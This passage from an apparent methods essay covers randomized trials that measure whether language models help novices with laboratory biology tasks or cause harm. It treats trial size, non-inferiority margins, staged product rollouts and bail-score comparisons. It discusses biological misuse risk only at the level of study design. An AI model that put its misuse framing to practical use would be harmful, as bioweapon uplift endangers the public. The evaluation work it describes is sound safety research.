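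Tacit knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because cell culture depends on it heavily and was the core task at which novices did best. More than half of them succeeded without models or a teacher. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks but need years to develop the judgment to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They cite the many students and amateurs who have learned such skills. Most students have teachers, though, and the low success rates in cloning and virus production show that eight weeks without one were not enough for most novices.

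Participants may also have used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture, although a model can comment on a photograph of an experiment. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but the uncertainty interval is wide, from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds. Participants who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit of heavy use.

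In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models themselves had made serious mistakes. In the cloning task, participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and later used the wrong ones.

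| Cloning task, AI arm | Participants |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people (21%) who had made the right choice succeeded at the physical work. By the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). If all 60 people had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is optimistic because people who chose correctly were probably also better in the laboratory. The recount also covered only the AI arm, so it cannot show whether novices without models chose better or worse. Still, it suggests that much of what looked like clumsiness was the result of bad advice, which a better model could correct without improving anyone's manual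 skill.

Participants who had models seem to have noticed the models' limits. Between the second week and the eighth, they came to think that the models helped them less, while participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, still believed that AI had sped them up after it had slowed them down, perhaps because a few lost hours are easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

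### Whether experts matter more

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist knows what to ask, can recognize a wrong answer and already has the manual skills, so may need a model to fill only one gap. If experts gain dangerous abilities before novices do, a government that waits for a trial to show that models help novices will act too late. Past attackers were often trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001 on a senior biodefence researcher.

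One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could. A country of 300 million people would then have 300 such people, but an average of only 0.2 would be among its 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Experts would pose the larger total risk only if each would-be attacker among them were over 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could easily be true while a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but not if models raised that chance even slightly. The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm, and that a novice's attack would be as deadly as an expert's.

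Experts may also not be the first to gain. They have less to learn, and their ability to spot mistakes becomes less useful as models make fewer of them. Working scientists may face physical limits too. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

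The objection is still a good reason to study both groups, since a trial of beginners cannot show what a model adds for someone with a degree. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors calls for pilot studies with experts but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success in original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ more than novices do, so the best ones could end up in the same arm of a small trial. Researchers could address this by giving each expert two similar tasks in random order, one with models and one without, although what experts learn in the first task could affect how they do in the second.

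### What the result says about newer models

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and METR notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. These improvements don't establish that novices would get better results in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test with 100 routine tasks, partly because older tests may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work. The new test doesn't include a person carrying out the experiment.

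After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core sequence in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts look low. If better advice doubled success at cloning, as the optimistic reading of the notebooks suggests, and nothing else improved, the share completing all three tasks would rise from about 5% to about 10%. A repeat with 77 people per arm would probably also fail to detect that change.

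## What uplift and harm studies can take from field trials, and what they cannot

Most uplift studies are too small to reliably detect a doubling of success on a difficult task. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 such studies with the people who ran them, and the median study had 110 participants. If half of those participants had AI and it doubled their success rate from 6% to 12%, the study would have about a 20% chance of detecting the difference.

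The interviewees described nine problems and suggested remedies for them.

| Problem | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|
| The tasks cover only some of the ways to do harm | Libraries of tasks that research groups share |
| It is unclear which tools the control group should have | Agreed conventions for common settings |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Studies of products that companies release in phases |
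| Skill with AI varies and keeps growing | Measuring it, training participants, balancing the arms |
| The model changes during the study | A guarantee from the provider to keep one version available |
| Control participants get AI, or learn from people who have it | Restricted laptops, separate schedules, an amnesty for those who admit it |
| Participants know they have AI and expect it to help | Graders who don't know the arm, statistical checks afterwards |
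| Secrecy hides how researchers ran the study | Advisory boards, fuller reports for a restricted audience |
| Results go out of date | Fixed points of comparison for later studies |

Medical researchers have had to deal with versions of most of these problems. Paskov and colleagues consider only one, changes to the model during a study, to be truly specific to language models.

### Whom to randomize and what to compare

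Randomizing individuals usually works in an uplift study if the researchers can keep the two arms apart. But putting the arms in separate rooms can accidentally create clusters. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a participant who contaminates a shared laboratory hood and spoils other people's samples. If ten people from the same arm share each laboratory and the intracluster correlation is 0.05, the trial needs 45% more people than it would without clustering.

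The unit of randomization should also match the threat. To learn whether AI helps small teams, researchers would have to randomize teams. A team of four would count as one observation, so the trial would need about four times as many people as one that randomizes individuals.

For a decision about releasing a model, the control group should have whatever people can already get, which now includes other AI models. But small increases can then add up unnoticed. If each of five models raises novices' success rate by 2 percentage points over the one before, the rate goes from 6% to 16%, yet no single trial would show an increase of more than 2 points. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Adding a third arm with a fixed set of older tools would measure the total increase, but would require 50% more participants. That arm also gets harder to maintain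 each year because AI-written text and AI search results are now all over the internet.

Giving the control group an older model in the same interface also lets researchers hide which model each participant has, so participants' expectations should affect both arms equally. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a set of 33 guidelines from May 2026, recommends an identical interface with the AI features switched off, but participants would notice the missing features at once.

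### Versions, use and outcomes

Unlike a drug, a language model may change during a trial. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. If a model changes for everyone on the same day, the comparison between the arms stays fair, but the result describes a mixture of versions. If it changes for some participants before others, people in the same arm no longer receive the same treatment. Providers can prevent both problems by keeping one version available until the trial ends, though that version may be obsolete by then. If the provider won't do this, researchers can at least log which version produced each reply.

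Field trials also show why researchers should record how much participants use the tool. Without such records, researchers could not have told whether the AI stethoscope failed to help or went unused. The May 2026 guidelines suggest defining adequate use in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. They use intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the effect on compliers as a check. Logs cost little, but people who know that someone will read their conversations may ask different questions.

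How well people use the model matters as much as how often they use it. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers studying the worst case therefore have to train their participants. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both arms, because training only the AI arm could also teach its members some biology.

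Researchers can arrange the outcomes as a ladder, from using the model to the harm that they are worried about.

| | Misuse study | Study of harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Asks the model about a method | Asks the model for advice |
| Decision | Chooses the right materials | Follows the advice |
| Intermediate outcome | Completes one laboratory step | Skips a doctor's appointment |
| Final outcome | Makes a harmless virus | Goes to hospital |
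| Harm of concern | Releases a dangerous virus | Dies or suffers lasting injury |

More people reach the lower steps, so a trial can measure them more precisely, and they show where people fail. But measuring them in a laboratory is expensive, because researchers must provide fresh materials at every step so that people who failed one can attempt the next. Testing every step separately also produces more false positives, so the guidelines call for a single main outcome, chosen in advance.

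No misuse study can measure the last row, so someone has to judge how well a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. Interviewees suggested asking experts, before the study, to make that judgment and to say what each possible result would imply about the real world. They also warned that a model may not help people follow the methods a study tests but still help them follow others.

### Monitoring harm and reporting the trial

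An independent safety board could review a chatbot trial as it would a drug trial, with the authority to make the developer withdraw the model from participants. The board should review results for vulnerable groups separately, since the kidney-alert trial's board missed the excess deaths partly because it never saw results by hospital. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that researchers should measure harms the same way in both arms, report all of them, and treat unequal dropout as a warning sign. It lists loss of skill and over-reliance among the possible harms. It also suggests offering AI to the control group after the study, which is fair to participants but ends the comparison, so the trial will not measure harms that take longer to appear.

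A developer reporting such a trial would have to combine two standards, because each covers only part of what the trial needs. CONSORT is the usual checklist for medical trials, and its extension CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, including the version of the algorithm and how people interacted with it. STREAM covers the reports that companies publish about new models. Under STREAM, these reports should state the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and the evidence that would prove the company's conclusion wrong. But STREAM is for benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift studies, for which it refers readers to medical standards such as CONSORT.

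The reports need improving. One interviewee found it hard to tell from them whether participants had spent a day or a week on a task, or had only taken a multiple-choice exam. CONSORT's diagram of how many people entered and left a trial is also useful. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, this diagram revealed exclusions that the methods section had described differently.

The main risk of full reporting is that some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues propose giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing its statement in the report. Outside readers must then trust that body's judgment, which is better than trusting the developer alone.

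### A safety claim needs a limit on harm

A trial can fail to find a significant increase in harm just because it has too few participants. To support a claim of safety, researchers should run a non-inferiority trial. The name comes from drug research, where a new drug may be acceptable if it is not much worse than the old one. Before the trial, researchers set the largest increase in harm they would accept, called the margin. They may claim safety only if the whole confidence interval for the increase in harm is below the margin.

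If the margin is 3 percentage points, a trial whose interval runs from 2 points fewer successes to 2.5 points more supports the claim. A trial whose interval runs from 2 points fewer to 8 points more does not, although neither trial found a significant difference. In the novice trial, the interval around the difference in success on the core tasks extends to an increase of about 7 points, so it would have met a margin of 10 points but not one of 5.

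The table gives the sample size needed for an 80% chance of reaching each goal when 6% of the control group succeed. It uses the same formula as for the Kenyan trial. The last three rows assume that the model has no effect.

| Goal | People per arm at the 5% level | People per arm at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 6% to 12% | 353 | about 600 |
| Rule out a rise of 6 points | 246 | 417 |
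| Rule out a rise of 3 points | 984 | about 1,670 |
| Rule out a rise of 1 point | about 8,850 | about 15,000 |

If the model helps slightly, the safety claim is much harder to establish. With a true rise from 6% to 7%, ruling out a rise of 3 points takes about 2,400 people per arm, instead of the 984 needed when there is no true rise.

Low use is more of a problem here than in a trial that looks for a benefit, because it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Suppose a model raises success by 6 points among people who use it seriously, but only 40% of participants do. The average rise across the whole arm is then 2.4 points, below the 3-point margin. The developer should have to show that the effect on compliers is below the margin too. Estimating that effect means dividing the whole-arm estimate by 0.4, which makes the confidence interval 2.5 times as wide, so the trial would need about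 six times as many people for the same precision.

Choosing the margin is hard because somebody must decide how much added risk is acceptable. A developer that wants to release its model benefits from a wide margin, so an outside body should set it, or at least see it before the trial starts.

### Is the 0.5% level right for safety?

The guidelines recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that early false positives would mislead a young field. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

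When the claim is a warning, this strictness makes a real danger easier to miss. With 353 people per arm, moving from the 5% to the 0.5% level lowers the chance of detecting a doubling of success from 80% to about 50%. It also lowers the chance of a false alarm in the harmful direction from 2.5% to 0.25%. If a doubling is as likely as no effect, the stricter level is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than 13 times as bad as missing a real doubling. If there is only a 10% chance that the model doubles success, a false alarm needs to be only about 1.5 times as bad.

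For a model that might help someone cause an outbreak, a false alarm means a delayed release or unnecessary safeguards. These are expensive, but they seem less bad than the outbreak risk they guard against, unless a doubling is very unlikely to begin with. The 5% significance level, or an even looser one, therefore seems better for raising an alarm.

A non-inferiority trial reverses the two errors, so a false positive means declaring a dangerous model safe. The stricter 0.5% threshold makes that less likely, so it suits claims of safety better than warnings. It requires about 70% more people, and the developer, who benefits from the claim, can reasonably be expected to pay for them.

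### Releasing a new capability in random order

Companies often release products in phases because they can't supply everyone at once. As one interviewee told Paskov and colleagues, coordinating these phases with researchers could provide experimental evidence at little extra cost. The company would have to randomize the order instead of setting it by region or type of customer.

Suppose a developer has built an agent that can send emails and make payments without asking for approval. It invites organizations to apply, and 240 do, each with 500 employees. They apply before the draw, so the developer can count how many withdraw on learning that they have to wait. (METR's trials with software developers showed how much this kind of selection can matter.)

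| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–6 | Months 7–10 | Months 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 80 organizations | – | agent | agent | agent |
| Next 80 | – | – | agent | agent |
| Last 80 | – | – | – | agent |

Researchers compare organizations with and without the agent in the same months and estimate its effect separately for each length of use to avoid the biases of stepped-wedge trials. The last 80 organizations don't get the agent until month 11, so researchers can measure its effect against a control group for eight months.

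This trial could measure fairly common harms inside the organizations, such as mistaken payments, leaked data, customer complaints and stress. It could also test for lost skill by switching the agent off for a day and comparing employees' work with that of people who never had it. Suppose 2% of employees make a costly mistake in a typical four-month period, and the intracluster correlation is 0.01. With 500 employees per organization, the design effect is about 6. The trial would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 2.65% in months 3 to 6.

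The trial would miss much rarer harms. If the agent caused a disaster for one employee in 100,000, we would expect 0.4 disasters among the 40,000 employees in the first group. Even if none occurred, the result would be compatible with a rate of about one in 13,000.

The trial would also miss harm to outsiders. If someone used the agent to defraud strangers, the victims could work for any of the 240 organizations or none, so the comparison would not reveal the increase in fraud. Criminals may not belong to a participating organization. The trial also could not measure what happens once everyone has such an agent, for example if attackers learn to trick it.

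Collecting the evidence would delay the developer's sales by up to eight months, and organizations that get tired of waiting might buy a competitor's agent, which would contaminate the control group. The plan also works only if the developer can switch the agent off when the safety board finds a problem.

### Comparing a person, an AI and both together

An uplift study usually compares people who have AI with people who don't. It should also consider how well the AI does alone, since language models sometimes do better without a novice directing them. The Dane County trial, in which a judge saw a risk score in a random half of cases, shows how researchers can compare people alone, people with AI, and AI alone, even if the AI never makes a decision.

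The judge could release an arrested person on a signature or require cash bail. Releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime is one kind of error, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved well is the other. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the people given bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can compare the judge's error rates with and without the score anyway. Suppose that these are the results for 100 people in each arm:

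| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then committed a crime | 15 | 13 |
| Released, committed no crime | 60 | 58 |
| Given cash bail | 25 | 29 |

The score prevents two wrongful releases. Random assignment should give both arms the same number of people, N, who would behave well if released. Without the score, N − 60 of them receive bail unnecessarily, and with it N − 58 do. Whatever N is, these two extra errors offset the two prevented releases, so the total number of errors stays the same. The method assumes that the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

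The score alone is harder to evaluate. In the real trial, it disagreed with the judge in about 30% of the cases where the judge didn't see it. In 20.7% of cases, the score recommended bail but the judge released the person, so the outcome is known. In 9.4%, the judge required bail but the score recommended release, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Assuming that all of them would have committed crimes, and then that none would, gives a range for the score's error rate relative to the judge's. Data from the arm where the judge did see the score narrow that range.

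In 1,891 first arrests, showing the judge the score did not clearly change the judge's error rate. The score alone would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did, and so would Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the score. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable to the score alone if an unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a wrongful release. These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases. Llama 3 is far behind today's models, and it had only a short list of facts, mostly from the criminal record.

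The comparison can come out differently elsewhere. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from a similar trial of the same score in Utah, where the judges were harsher than the score. In 52.7% of the cases where judges were not shown the score, they required cash bail although it recommended release. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, not whether intervening would help. Some people would commit a crime with or without bail. Similarly, a chatbot might correctly identify users at risk of harming themselves, but only a trial of its response could show whether it protects them.

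For misuse on a computer, testing the AI alone is cheap because it needs no participants. If the AI does much better alone than people do with its help, the average participant's result probably understates what a more skilled user could achieve. For misuse in a laboratory, a person or machine still has to do the physical work.

### How often to run trials, and what to record

Decision-makers rarely wait for a trial's final results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would provide the PSA score in all eligible cases from January 2020, as soon as random assignment ended. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarized the final report four years later in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. AI companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a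 model and releasing it.

Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the novice trial, proposes a compromise in an essay for METR. Developers would run quick benchmarks on every new model, and a separate team would run a trial on several models together about twice a year to check what the benchmark scores mean in practice. Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening a model's safeguards. Developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, because good ones take months to develop.

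The novice trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology benchmark. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people's full attention for over a year. But a trial large enough to settle the question would cost more. At the same cost per participant, about $12,400, detecting a rise from 6% to 12% would cost almost $9 million, and ruling out a rise of 3 points would cost about $24 million. The true figures would be lower because much of the cost is fixed. Researchers could also pool five half-yearly trials of the original size to get 385 people per arm, but the result would be an average across the different models used over more than two years.

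Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the small trial at Los Alamos, object to yes-or-no tests for uplift. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, that success is too hard to measure, and that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer. They would base the number of participants on how persistent an attacker is. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 participants with AI, to observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time.

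This rule is too lenient even for its own purpose. If 1% of people succeed, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including a success. A 95% chance takes about 300 people, and a single success still wouldn't show that the AI caused it. Differences between people are a reason to use random assignment and larger samples, not to give up on a comparison. Whatever regulators need, a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a go or no-go answer.

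A trial can test its main outcome against a margin and still keep the detailed records that Romero-Severson and colleagues want. They suggest turning the points where participants got stuck into benchmarks for testing new models without participants, which would make Righetti's quick tests more realistic. These benchmarks would still miss any new ways a later model helps people.

### What these trials cannot measure

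Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students, employees or hired experts, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Bonuses for success can make participants more determined, but they give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. Participants in uplift studies are recruited to attempt the task, so the studies cannot measure whether AI changes how many people try. If a model doubled the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed, it would double the risk, but the trial would find no uplift.

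Catastrophes are too rare for a trial to measure their frequency, even if it includes every customer of a large company. A trial can estimate one part of the risk, such as how much a model raises the chance of completing a laboratory task. The rest of the estimate has to come from forecasts, judgment and intelligence about attackers, all of which are much less certain than the trial's results.

An average can also hide a large effect on the most capable users. Suppose a model raises the success rate of the most skilled 1% of people from 20% to 60% and does nothing for everyone else, who succeed 6% of the time. The overall rate rises by 0.4 percentage points, which would take about 58,000 people per arm to detect. If researchers knew who the skilled people were and recruited only them, 20 per arm would be enough. Testing whether an effect differs between groups in a mixed sample takes about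 four times as many people as testing the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Small trials with carefully chosen experts may therefore be a better use of resources than larger trials with whoever is available.

Finally, results go out of date quickly, and researchers can't rerun a trial on a new model without recruiting new people. One interviewee pointed out that readers often confuse how much a model helps people now with how much it will help in a few years, when they have learned to use it better. Newer models and more experienced users will usually increase uplift, so a finding that AI helps people do something dangerous is likely to hold for longer than a finding that it doesn't. But better safeguards can make a model less useful to attackers even as its abilities grow.
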